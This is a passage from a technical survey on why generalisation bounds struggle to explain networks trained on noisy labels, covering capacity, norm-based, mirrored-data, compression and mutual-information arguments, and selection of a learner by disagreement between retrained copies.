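| DINOv2, a large network trained on images without labels | 99.3% | 95.7% | 83.2% |

With DINOv2 features, this simple method beat the leading specialised method on CIFAR-100 by more than nine points. On the worst CIFAR-10 labels it was slightly behind, at 95.7% against 96.3%. Much of this performance comes from the features, since the same linear classifier on either set of ResNet-50 features fell well short of the specialised methods on CIFAR-100.

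The experiment avoids the capacity problem in one respect, because the noisy labels had no influence on the features and the learner therefore chose from a small class. But the theorem compares the result with the best possible predictor only if the class contains the best predictor of the noisy labels, and whether it does depends on the features. The classifier on raw pixels lost only three points to the noise but was still wrong on most images. The theorem does not address why DINOv2 produces features that separate the classes so well, which is a question about how a deep network generalises.

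A further experiment supports this reading, because most of the robustness disappeared once the noisy labels could change the features. Zhu and colleagues then trained the whole network, starting from the fitted linear classifier. A small version of DINOv2 improved from 96.1% to 98.2% with correct labels, but fell from 91.1% to 67.4% with the worst human labels.

The theory also matches the experiment less closely than it appears to. Zhu and colleagues estimate that ε is at most 4% for the worst labels, close to the observed loss of 3.5 points. They got that estimate by comparing linear classifiers trained on clean and noisy labels, so it largely measures the same loss again. The theorem also concerns the classifier with the fewest training mistakes, whereas logistic regression minimises a smooth convex loss. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* cites proofs that convex losses can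 lack noise tolerance, and *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* notes that even mild symmetric noise can reduce a linear model to near-random guessing. The theorem does not explain why that did not happen on these features.

### Robust losses and data augmentation

Some newer methods need neither flip rates nor fixed features, because they use a symmetric loss, meaning one whose sum over all K possible labels is the same for every prediction. Symmetric noise only rescales and shifts the expected value of such a loss, just as it does for error rates, so the same prediction rule minimises the expected loss on noisy and clean labels. An example is the mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the label. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) shows how to extract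 a symmetric part from any loss by subtracting its average over the labels.

This guarantee concerns the expected loss over the whole data distribution, not a finite sample, so it does not involve the model's capacity. On a finite training set, a network that gives probability one to every noisy label has a mean absolute error of zero, the lowest possible value, so the symmetric loss does not rule out memorisation. Lemire Paquin and colleagues report that networks trained with the mean absolute error learn slowly and tend to underfit, which suggests that the loss's robustness in practice is partly due to incomplete training. They also prove a bound that depends on the size of the network's weights, but it compares ideal minimisers of two losses and does not depend on the number of examples.

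*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on classification error. Its method minimises the worst-case loss over all distributions whose average feature values are close to those in the training set. The bound holds if the true distribution is among them, and the tolerance needed for m features grows only like √(log m). The statistical argument assumes that the features are fixed in advance, so it does not apply as it stands to a deep network trained end to end, where the same labels shape the features. If the labels are noisy, the training averages reflect the noisy distribution, and the bound applies to error measured against noisy labels.

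*Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) studies the practice of training on altered copies of the inputs, such as rotated images. Its bounds contain terms that shrink like 1/√n and a term for how far augmentation moves an input on average, but no term for the size of the model class. They rely on Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed classifier, so they do not cover a classifier that training selects. Zheng and Teng, who warn that their proofs may contain minor errors, infer from the extra terms that augmentation makes generalisation worse. However, a larger upper bound does not imply a larger error, and in some of the experiments they set out to explain, augmentation helped substantially with 80% label noise.

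## Why bounds based on capacity fail for networks that fit the noise

The capacity term in the standard guarantees never becomes small enough to make them useful for a network that can fit any labels. Theorists first tried to fix these guarantees by measuring the trained weights instead of counting parameters. They later proved that whole families of bounds cannot work, although each proof covers less than its paper's title suggests.

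### Counting labellings

The VC dimension of a set of binary classifiers is the largest number V for which some V inputs can be labelled in all 2^V possible ways by classifiers in the set. For straight lines in the plane, it is 3. Lines can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

Capacity enters the bound because Hoeffding's inequality covers only one classifier chosen in advance. To cover N classifiers at once, we allow each a failure probability of δ/N, which makes the margin for n examples √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/2n). An infinite class still produces only finitely many labellings of n inputs, and N can roughly stand for that number. (The full proof also uses an imaginary second sample, which changes the constants.) When n exceeds the VC dimension V, the number of labellings is at most (en/V)^V. For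 lines and 10,000 points, this limit is about 7 × 10¹¹, whose natural logarithm is only 27, so the margin is about 4 percentage points. If a class can produce all 2ⁿ labellings, ln N is n ln 2 and the margin is at least √(ln 2/2), or 59 percentage points, however large n is, which is more than the 50% error rate of guessing between two classes.

Rademacher complexity, 𝓡, measures capacity more finely but leads to the same result. It is again the average quality of the class's best match to random signs, which for classifiers is the share of signs matched minus the share missed. A single classifier matches half of the signs on average, so its 𝓡 is zero. With N classifiers, 𝓡 is at most √(2 ln N/n), or about 0.04 for 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 inputs. A class that can match every assignment has 𝓡 = 1, the maximum. The guarantee is

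noisy error ≤ training error + 𝓡 + √(ln(1/δ)/2n),

which is vacuous when 𝓡 = 1. A class that can match only 95% of any set of signs still has 𝓡 of at least 0.9. Restricting the class to networks that training can actually reach does not help much, because in the random-label experiments ordinary training found networks that fit nearly all the labels.

### Measuring the weights

Fitting random labels generally takes larger weights than fitting true ones, so a bound based on the size of the trained weights might distinguish the two cases. For linear predictors the calculation is short. Suppose the weight vector has length at most B. The best match to signs s₁, …, sₙ then has value (B/n)‖Σ sᵢxᵢ‖. When the squared length is averaged over the signs, the cross terms cancel and leave the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs. If T is the average squared length of an input,

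𝓡 ≤ B √(T/n).

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. Bounds for classification also divide by the margin γ, the amount by which the right class's score exceeds the others on the training examples. Bounds for deep networks replace B with the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch an input), multiplied by a measure of how far the weights have moved from their starting values.

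Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether such bounds fall as the number of training examples, n, grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, while the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. Doubling the data cut the error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by about 60%. As n grew, the weights moved further from their starting values, and the product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n. Networks trained on two separate samples from the same starting weights also ended further apart as n grew, so measuring distance from a better central point would not have helped. The bounds scaled better with n when each update used a larger batch.

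Those experiments added no label noise. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, calculated the effect of label noise in a linear regression where a few input coordinates determine the label and very many weak "junk" coordinates carry no information. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest weight vector that fits every label exactly. Its overfitting is benign here because it fits the noise using the junk coordinates, which hardly affect predictions on new inputs. But fitting the noise makes its squared length B² grow nearly in proportion to n/T, so B²T/n approaches the noise variance σ² and the bound on 𝓡 approaches σ instead of zero.

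A more careful proof could not make this approach work. Zhou and colleagues show that the set of weight vectors whose norm is at most the interpolator's contains predictors whose training and true errors differ by an amount that grows without limit.

Bounds developed for clean labels do not carry over to noisy ones either. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) reviews several such bounds for overparameterised networks. One assumes that the labels contain no noise. When independent noise is added, another becomes vacuous and a third leaves at least a constant excess risk.

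### A gap that more data cannot close

A constant factor in a bound matters far more when labels are noisy. Such factors matter little in classical theory because the generalisation gap goes to zero, so twice the gap does too. But under symmetric noise between two classes, the gap of an interpolating network with clean error c is ρ + (1−2ρ)c, which never falls below ρ.

In the earlier example, with ρ = 0.2, a clean error of 5% and a gap of 0.23, a bound that is too large by a factor of two gives 0.46, which certifies a clean error of only (0.46 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 43%. Guessing gives 50%. In general, a bound that is a times the true gap certifies a clean error of

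a·c + (a−1)·ρ/(1−2ρ).

The second term does not depend on the network's quality or on the amount of data. At ρ = 0.2 and a = 2 it is 33 percentage points, so even a perfect classifier would have a certified error of 33%. Without label noise, a network with a clean error of 5% would have a certified error of 10% at a = 2. To certify 10% for the same network at ρ = 0.2, the bound could exceed the true gap by at most 13%.

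Capacity bounds are rarely accurate enough to explain interpolation. Zhou and colleagues quote a 2019 talk in which Mikhail Belkin, who studies the subject, said that no uniform bounds had constants tight enough to explain it and that there was "no reason they should exist".

### A mirrored data set

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether uniform convergence could fail even in its tightest form. Their main example is a linear classifier for two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has a few signal coordinates, equal to 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n, and D noise coordinates. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance 32/D, so their squares sum to about 32.

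The learner starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step. Its signal weights become 2nu, and its noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The classifier is correct when its output times y is positive. The signal always contributes 2n × 2 × ‖u‖² = 4 to this product, and the noise contribution depends on where the input came from.

| Input | Signal | Noise | Total | Result |
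|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 | correct |
| New example | 4 | near 0 | about 4 | almost always correct |
| Training example with its noise coordinates negated | 4 | about −32 | about −28 | wrong |

The noise weights include each training example's noise vector, so their inner product with that vector is about 32, its squared length. A new example's noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the noise weights. If D is 1,000 times n, the noise contribution on a new example has a standard deviation of about 1, so it overturns the signal in only a tiny fraction of cases.

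If the noise coordinates of every training example are negated, the classifier misclassifies every example in the resulting data set. Gaussian noise is symmetric about zero, so this data set was as likely to be drawn as the original.

The tightest uniform bound covers only the classifiers that the learner produces from a collection of typical training sets, chosen to have total probability at least 1−δ. The bound is the largest absolute difference between true error and training error over all pairings of these classifiers with these training sets. It includes every pairing because uniform convergence must hold for all the classifiers at once.

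If δ = 1/4, at most a quarter of training sets, by probability, lie outside the collection, and at most a quarter have a mirror image outside it. So at least half are in the collection along with their mirror images. Nearly all of these yield a classifier with true error below some tiny ε but 100% error on the mirror image, so the bound is at least 1−ε. Discarding the data sets on which classifiers fail does not avoid this, because each classifier fails on a different one and the discarded sets can have total probability at most δ.

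Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The network had to tell which of two spheres an input lay on, where the spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. Moving every training point to the other sphere and swapping its label gave another equally likely data set, and the trained network misclassified every point in it. Yet as the training set grew to about 65,000 examples, the network's error on ordinary new points kept falling. The boundary between the classes bulged past both spheres near each training point, but mostly stayed between them elsewhere. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small distortions around the training data.

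Every label in both examples is correct. The noise in the linear example is in the inputs, so the true gap is almost zero and the floor at ρ does not cause the failure. The theorem rules out explaining this learner's success with a bound on the absolute difference between training error and true error that holds for all its typical outputs at once. It does not cover one-sided bounds, which limit only how far true error can exceed training error. It also does not show that uniform convergence must fail for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

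Bartlett and Long object that the mirrored data only make an accurate classifier appear inaccurate, whereas a guarantee of accuracy requires showing that inaccurate classifiers rarely perform well on the sample. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem would not apply to a one-sided bound, but note that existing proofs in effect bound both directions. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in their examples. The objection limits what the theorem proves about future methods, but it does not tighten the existing bounds.

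### Restricting the comparison to interpolators

Zhou and colleagues extended the mirror argument to noisy labels, using their regression with junk coordinates. In the simplest case, no coordinate carries any signal and the labels are pure noise with variance σ². A predictor that interpolates the mirrored data then outputs −y wherever the original label is y. Its average squared error on the original data is the average of (−y − y)², which is 4σ², while its true error on noisy labels approaches σ². The gap is 3σ², with or without signal. Since an interpolator has zero training error, a two-sided bound can at best limit its true error to 3σ², three times the actual value. This rules out any two-sided proof that overfitting is benign in this problem, even one that considers only the learner's typical outputs.

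The predictor responsible for this failure does not interpolate the original data. Zhou and colleagues therefore proposed bounds that hold uniformly over interpolators only, and proved one for their junk-coordinate problem. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, then proved one for linear regression with any Gaussian distribution of inputs. With high probability, every interpolator no longer than B satisfies

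noisy squared error ≤ (1+η) B²T/n,

where η goes to zero as n grows, provided that B is at least the length of the true weight vector w*.

The length of the minimum-norm interpolator is at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T) when the inputs vary in many weak directions of similar strength. The first part represents the signal and the second is the cost of fitting the noise. Substituting this for B gives approximately

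(σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))²,

which approaches σ², the lowest possible noisy error, when T/n goes to zero. Here the leading constant is exactly right in the limit, as it has to be for a gap that does not vanish. The bound also covers other interpolators. One that is 10% longer than the shortest has a noisy error of at most about 1.21σ² in the limit, so moderately imperfect optimisation does limited damage.

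Koehler and colleagues show that uniform convergence can explain benign overfitting, but their proof depends heavily on Gaussian inputs. They see no reason why such bounds should not hold more widely, but leave the question open. Their proof also guarantees only slow convergence. The underlying theorem has a leading factor 1+β, where β includes a constant that could be as large as 66. With that constant and δ = 0.05, the factor falls to 2 at about 13,000 examples and to 1.1 only at about 1.3 million.

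### Comparing with a surrogate

Uniform convergence can also be useful when it fails for the trained predictor itself. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare that predictor with a surrogate, a related predictor that depends less on the details of the training data. The trained predictor's gap is then the sum of three parts:

1. its true error minus the surrogate's true error;
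2. the surrogate's generalisation gap;
3. the surrogate's training error minus its own.

For minimum-norm regression, the surrogate Negrea and colleagues use is the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. The gap between its training and test error goes to zero uniformly under conditions for benign overfitting taken from earlier work. Its training error is the average squared noise, so the third part approaches σ². The first part is the harm done by fitting the noise, which matters most for label noise. Uniform convergence does not limit this part, so they use an existing direct calculation for it. Their proof therefore defends uniform convergence only as one step of an argument. Practitioners also cannot construct this surrogate without the clean labels.

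They also describe a way of building surrogates that does not require removing label noise. In their example, strings of 2d bits are labelled by whether most of the bits are ones. Their learner misclassifies an input only if the input is absent from the training set but the string with every bit flipped is present. With 40 bits and 1,000 examples, its error is below one in a billion, yet the largest two-sided difference between training error and true error, over all the classifiers it could produce, is almost 1, because each classifier misclassifies the flipped version of its own training set. The surrogate averages over classifiers retrained after randomly redrawing some bits of every training input. With 20 of the 40 bits redrawn, their formula limits the original classifier's expected gap between the two errors to about 0.7%.

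### Bounds that use only the trained predictor

Bartlett and Long's main theorem also concerns minimum-norm linear regression, but it covers bounds derived by any argument, not just uniform convergence. It applies to any bound on excess risk that depends only on the trained predictor, the number of examples n and δ, holds for a broad range of distributions, and worsens by at most a constant factor when the sample grows to up to twice its size. For certain ordinary distributions with Gaussian inputs, the true excess risk falls at least as fast as 1/√n, but for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least one half.

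The proof compares two situations that produce the same predictors. In the first, inputs come from a continuous distribution, so none repeats, and fitting the noise is harmless. In the second, all training and test inputs come from a pool of 2n inputs drawn beforehand from that distribution. A training set of about 1.4n draws contains roughly half of the pool, and about 35% of the pool appears in it exactly once. At an input that appears once, the interpolator outputs that input's noisy training label. A test label there has fresh noise, so the squared error averages 2σ² instead of σ². The excess risk is therefore at least about 0.35σ², however large n becomes.

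When an input repeats, minimum-norm regression uses only the average of that input's labels. Bartlett and Long choose the label noise in the first situation to match those averages, so the trained predictors have the same distribution in both situations. A bound that uses only the predictor and the sample size has to be large in the second situation, so it is large in the first too. The sample sizes differ by a factor of about 1.4, which is why the theorem restricts how quickly the bound can worsen with n.

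This argument depends on label noise, because repeating a correct label would do no harm. A bound that also used the training inputs could detect the repetitions, and a held-out test set would show the difference directly. Knowing the training error would also help, because no function can fit two different labels for the same input. Koehler and colleagues use this last point to explain why their own bound, which applies only to predictors with zero training error, does not contradict the theorem. Their bound also assumes Gaussian inputs, so it need not hold for the pool.

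### Can any formula estimate the error?

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) consider formulas that can use both the trained classifier and the entire training set to estimate the classifier's true error. They call a class of classifiers estimable if one such formula is close to the true error, with high probability, for every learning algorithm and every distribution that some classifier in the class labels perfectly. They prove that a class with VC dimension d is not estimable to within about 1/8 when the training set has at most d/2 examples.

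Suppose the class can label d inputs in every possible way, and the true labels are random. After n draws, at least d−n inputs remain unseen. One learner always favours a particular classifier, which happens to be the true one, so its error is zero. Another picks at random among the classifiers that fit the training data and gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its error is at least about (d−n)/2d. The formula uses only the training set and a classifier that fits it, so it gives the same estimate whichever learner produced that classifier. The best estimate is halfway between the two errors, which is off by about (d−n)/4d, or 1/8 when n = d/2.

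The labels in this argument are all correct, and allowing noisy labels would only make it harder for a formula to be accurate. Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem covers VC and Rademacher bounds and those based on spectral norms, but they acknowledge that others may disagree about which published bounds it covers. The theorem rules out a formula that is accurate for every combination of learner and distribution. It does not show that a given bound is loose for a given network, or apply to held-out data or to bounds that make suitable assumptions about the learner or the distribution.

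Knowing the learning algorithm is not always enough to estimate its error accurately. Gastpar and colleagues consider labels that are weighted sums of the input coordinates, modulo 11. Any two different rules of this kind agree on only one input in eleven, so a learner that outputs such a rule has an error of either zero or about 91%. Suppose the learner is biased towards rules from a certain family. If the true rule belongs to the family, this bias helps the learner find it. If not, the learner may still find a rule in the family that fits every training label. Below a certain sample size the two cases are hard to tell apart, and any estimate misses the true error by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4, compared with 0.5 for a random guess between the two possible errors.

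*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects this difficulty to instability. It proves that tight bounds exist for learners whose loss is sufficiently stable when several training examples are removed, and that certain inductive biases make a learner too unstable to have one. Interpolation does not necessarily make a learner unstable. The nearest-neighbour rule fits every wrong label, but removing an example changes its predictions only for inputs whose nearest neighbour was that example.

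One impossibility result applies when the number of training examples, n, is at most √d/10, where d is the VC dimension. If the learner fits the data with a rule from a particular set whenever it can, then for some family of problems every estimate of its generalisation error is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. For a network with a VC dimension of ten million, the result covers only training sets of up to about 300 examples. Whether similar results hold for n between √d and d is an open question.

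### A soft preference for simple solutions

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are the wrong tools for explaining how deep networks generalise. A model class can be flexible enough to fit noise and still generalise if the learner prefers simple solutions. One of Wilson's examples is a high-order polynomial with larger penalties on higher-order coefficients. It can fit complicated data, but fitting it to points on a straight line produces that line.

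The corresponding bound is a small change to the Hoeffding argument for N classifiers. Instead of an equal share δ/N, each classifier h receives a share δP(h) of the failure probability, where P is a set of weights fixed before seeing the data and summing to at most one. With probability at least 1−δ, every classifier then satisfies

noisy error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/2n).

If P favours classifiers with short descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C for a classifier h that compresses to C bits. With 50,000 examples, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a margin of 8.4 percentage points, however many parameters it has. Other networks in the class that fit random labels do not affect this margin, so the objection from random-label experiments does not apply. Researchers have computed non-vacuous bounds of this kind, and related PAC-Bayes bounds, for large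 networks.

Wilson also claims that these bounds describe benign overfitting. As evidence, Wilson trained a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, on CIFAR-10 with altered labels. It fitted the noisy labels perfectly and still generalised reasonably well. The probability that the model assigns to the training data in advance, which is closely related to PAC-Bayes bounds, fell as the share of altered labels rose. The experiment shows that benign overfitting is not specific to deep networks and that this probability changes with noise in the right direction, but it doesn't show that the resulting bound is small.

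The bound above cannot be small for an interpolating network when many labels are wrong. Specifying which labels are wrong takes on average H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1−ρ) log₂(1−ρ) bits per example, or 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.2. Anyone with the training inputs and their true classes could use an interpolating network to identify the wrong labels, so the network's description must be at least that long on average. The margin is then at least about √(0.72 × ln 2/2), or 50 points, so the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing between two classes. More data do not help, because the description grows in proportion to n. At a noise rate of 5%, the margin is still at least about 31 points.

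Part of this looseness comes from using Hoeffding's inequality. A classifier with noisy error p fits all n independent examples with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Using this probability instead lowers the best possible limit on noisy error at ρ = 0.2 from 50% to 39%, which corresponds to a clean error of 32%.

A soft preference for simplicity gives a much better guarantee when the network has not fitted the wrong labels. Suppose the network compresses to 1,000 bits and has a training error of 23% at ρ = 0.2. With 50,000 examples, the noisy error is at most 31.4%, so the clean error is at most about 19%.

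## Why bounds based on stored information fail, and what could replace them

A compression bound grows with the length of a network's full description, which includes details unrelated to the data, such as the random initial weights. Information-theoretic bounds grow only with the amount of information the trained weights contain about the training set. This amount is often smaller than the description length, but fitting wrong labels still makes it large.

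Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A quantity that takes the value y with probability p(y) has entropy H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine the value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads one time in five has 0.72 bits. The mutual information I(A;B) is the average amount by which learning B reduces the entropy of A. It is zero if A and B are independent.

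### The mutual-information bound

Let S be a training set of n examples and W the weights that training produces from it. Both are random, because another draw of the data would give another S and usually another W. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that the size of the expected generalisation gap is at most

√(2σ² I(W;S)/n).

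Information is measured in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats), and σ describes the spread of the loss, with σ = 1/2 for error rates. If W were independent of S, the training error would on average equal the true error, as it does for a classifier chosen in advance. I(W;S) measures how strongly W depends on S.

When training can return only N different classifiers, I(W;S) is at most ln N, so the bound is at most √(ln N/(2n)), close to the Hoeffding margin for N classifiers. The bound is smaller if most training sets lead to the same few classifiers, and the number of parameters does not appear in it. However, it limits only the average gap over training sets. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) also notes that I(W;S) can be infinite when the data are continuous and training is deterministic.

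### Limiting what the weights hold about the labels

Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, split the information into two parts. Writing Xⁿ for the training inputs and Yⁿ for their labels,

I(W;S) = I(W;Xⁿ) + I(W;Yⁿ | Xⁿ).

The second part is the information the weights give about the labels beyond what the inputs give. Keeping it small prevents memorisation. If noise changes 80% of MNIST labels to random wrong digits, the predictions of a network with none of this information must differ from at least 80% of its training labels on average. With 1 bit per example, the minimum falls to 40.5%.

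Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to limit this information during training. Training normally uses the label to compute a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's outputs. In their method, LIMIT, a second network learns to predict that gradient from the image alone, and the classifier trains on the prediction. Random label errors can't be predicted from the image, so the predicted gradient mostly reflects the correct class. With 80% of MNIST labels wrong, accuracy on clean test images rose from 87.2% to 97.7%. On Clothing1M, a million photographs of clothes with roughly 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 71.4%, and a competing method reached 71.2%.

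These gains are not a guarantee. The second network also learns from the noisy labels and can memorise them, so Harutyunyan and colleagues had to penalise large predicted gradients to prevent this. They also describe the label information in the weights as hard to compute or even approximate, which makes the bound hard to evaluate.

### Every interpolator stores the same amount of noise

Harutyunyan and colleagues observed that when a network fits the noise, its label information grows in proportion to n, so the bound stops shrinking. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, made this exact. For every interpolator,

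I(W;Yⁿ | Xⁿ) = n H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains in one noisy label once its input is known. The proof takes two steps. Before anyone sees the weights, the n labels are independent given their inputs, so their total entropy is n H(Y|X). Someone who has the weights can run the network on the training inputs and read off every label, so no entropy remains. The difference is n H(Y|X).

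Since I(W;S) is at least this large, the mutual-information bound for an interpolator is at least √(2σ² H(Y|X)), with the entropy in nats. With two classes, inputs that determine the true label, and ρ = 0.2, this minimum is 50 percentage points, the same as for the compression bound.

Nikolaou's main example shows how little the stored information says about accuracy. Each input consists of a whole number from 0 to 7 and 16 irrelevant random bits. The true label is 1 if the number is at least 4, and noise flips it with probability 0.2 for even numbers and 0.1 for odd ones. H(Y|X) is then 0.595 bits, so an interpolator trained on 4,096 examples stores about 2,437 bits of label noise. The bound on its gap is at least

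√(2 × ¼ × 0.595 × 0.693) ≈ 0.45.

Nikolaou trained five kinds of learner that fit essentially all the labels. Their excess risks ranged from 0.001 to 0.131. Since the Bayes error is 0.15, their actual generalisation gaps ranged from about 0.15 to 0.28, while the floor was 0.45 for all five. A few identical training inputs had conflicting labels, which left a training error of 0.1%, but this barely changes the floor.

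A learner that does not interpolate can avoid this floor. For two classes, Nikolaou's general theorem subtracts the entropy of the training error from H(Y|X). If a network stops training with 20% training error at ρ = 0.2, the two entropies are equal, so the theorem no longer requires the network to store any information.

### Asking only which examples the network saw

Conditional mutual information (CMI) is defined using n pairs of examples, with a coin toss deciding which member of each pair joins the training set. It is the information that the trained weights give about the coin tosses to someone who can see all the pairs. CMI is always finite, because n coin tosses carry at most n bits. For error rates, the expected generalisation gap is at most √(2 CMI/n), with CMI in nats.

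Nikolaou argues that CMI cannot separate good interpolators from bad ones either, because the bound is at least the Bayes error for both. This objection is weak because an interpolator's true gap is also at least the Bayes error. A direct calculation is more informative. An interpolator classifies the training member of each pair correctly, so its two losses reveal which member was used for training exactly when it misclassifies the other. The losses therefore carry R bits per pair, where R is the noisy error, and the bound is at least √(2R ln 2).

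This floor rises with R, so the bound does depend on accuracy. But the floor exceeds 50% once R exceeds 18%, and with two classes and symmetric noise at ρ = 0.2, every interpolator has a noisy error of at least 20%. Sharper formulas exist for learners with low training error, but using them with measured losses amounts to testing the network on held-out noisy labels.

### Large information without wrong labels

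Information bounds can also fail on easy problems without labels. In *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, Livni (2023) studied examples z that are vectors with d entries, each +1/√d or −1/√d. The learner must choose a vector w, with Euclidean norm at most 1, that minimises the expected value of ‖w − z‖². The best choice is the true mean of z. Averaging the n training examples comes within 1/n of the lowest possible loss, whatever d is, and even uniform convergence gives a guarantee of order 1/√n that does not depend on d.

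Livni proved that for any learner with an excess risk of at most ε, there is some distribution of examples for which the mutual information between the learner's output and its training set is at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), ignoring logarithms. With n and ε fixed, this quantity grows in proportion to d. Each coordinate has its own unknown average, and an accurate estimate of it must be correlated with the training values in that coordinate. Each correlation reveals a little about the training set, and the d contributions add up. Adding random noise to the output does not help, because noise strong enough to hide the training set also destroys the accuracy. A finer version of the argument shows that the resulting generalisation bound is at best of order √(d/n), the same order as counting parameters gives.

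Later work found similar limits for CMI. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, considered only the difference between the losses on the two members of each pair. For a family of linear predictors with at least about as many dimensions as examples, every accurate learner has some distribution under which these differences reveal on the order of n bits, although its generalisation gap is at most of order 1/√n. The differences are tiny, but they still identify which member was used for training in many of the pairs, and mutual information measures how well they do this regardless of their size.

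Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore discard fine detail before measuring information. They project the weights onto a random space of far fewer dimensions, round the result, and add a term ε for the resulting change in the generalisation gap. On Livni's problem and related ones, this restores a bound of order 1/√n. The method would help less with a network that interpolates noisy labels. If the compressed network no longer fits the noise, its gap may be small, but ε must then cover most of the original gap, which is at least ρ for two classes with symmetric noise. As with Negrea and colleagues' surrogates, the harm done by fitting the noise would need a separate calculation.

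### Noise that reaches new predictions

Nikolaou proposes measuring how much a learner's predictions on new inputs depend on the particular training set. The expressed information V(x) is the entropy of the classes the learner predicts for a fixed new input x when retrained on each of many fresh training sets. It is zero if every training set gives the same prediction.

For two classes, V(x) has a direct connection with excess risk. Call the most frequent prediction at x the usual one, and let π(x) be the probability that a retrained network departs from it, so that V(x) is the entropy of a coin with bias π(x). Let m(x) be the difference between the probabilities of the two labels at x. Predicting the less likely label raises the error probability there by m(x). The expected excess risk is therefore the average over inputs of

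- m(x) π(x) where the usual prediction is the best one;
- m(x) (1 − π(x)) where it is not.

Nikolaou calls the second situation modal bias. Without it, the excess risk is at least the average of m(x) h⁻¹(V(x)) and at most half the average of m(x) V(x), where h⁻¹ converts an entropy back into a probability of at most one half. Suppose ρ = 0.2, the input determines the true label, and a network's usual answer is always correct, but at each input 5% of retrained copies give a different answer. Then V is 0.29 bits, m is 0.6 and the excess risk is 3%. Someone who knew only the average V could place the excess risk between 3% and 8.6%.

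In the example with 16 irrelevant bits, expressed information ranks the five learners correctly.

| Learner | Expressed information | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 bits | 0.1% |
| Random forest (a vote of many decision trees) | 0.045 bits | 0.5% |
| Gradient boosting (trees that correct earlier trees) | 0.406 bits | 6.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 bits | 12.5% |
| Single full-depth decision tree | 0.660 bits | 13.1% |

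Nikolaou built the memorise-and-smooth learner to show that storing noise need not do harm. It returns the stored label for any input in its training set. For other inputs, it takes a majority vote among training examples that share the input's whole number, so a single wrong label almost never changes the outcome. A small neural network trained to interpolate the same kind of data performed worse. As the number of examples grew from 256 to 4,096, its expressed information rose from 0.35 to 0.47 bits and its excess risk rose from 5.1% to 7.5%.

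Nikolaou shows that V is a rescaled form of the variance in older bias–variance analyses of classification, so the decomposition is not new. It identifies where the excess risk comes from but does not explain why training a particular deep network makes V small or large.

### Choosing a learner by disagreement

Expressed information can be estimated without held-out labels. Nikolaou trained two copies of each learner on separate halves of the data and compared their predictions on unlabelled inputs. With two copies, the estimate depends only on how often they disagree. The halves must not overlap, because copies trained on the same wrong label tend to make the same mistake on nearby inputs, which hides the effect of the noise.

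The test covered 225 cases, combining 15 data sets of at most 2,000 examples each with three types of label noise and five random repetitions. The candidates were six learners designed to interpolate, including a neural network with 512 hidden units. The table shows how many percentage points higher the chosen learner's clean test error was than the best candidate's. For cross-validation, it also shows how many parts Nikolaou split the data into.

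| Selection method | Symmetric noise | Class-dependent noise | Instance-dependent noise | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on a held-out fifth | 0.83 | 2.18 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Cross-validation, two parts | 0.68 | 1.73 | 0.53 | 1.24 |
| Cross-validation, five parts | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 4.99 |
| Least disagreement between halves | 0.22 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 1.25 |

On average across all the cases, choosing by disagreement did as well as five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation. Choosing at random would have been 8.5 points worse.

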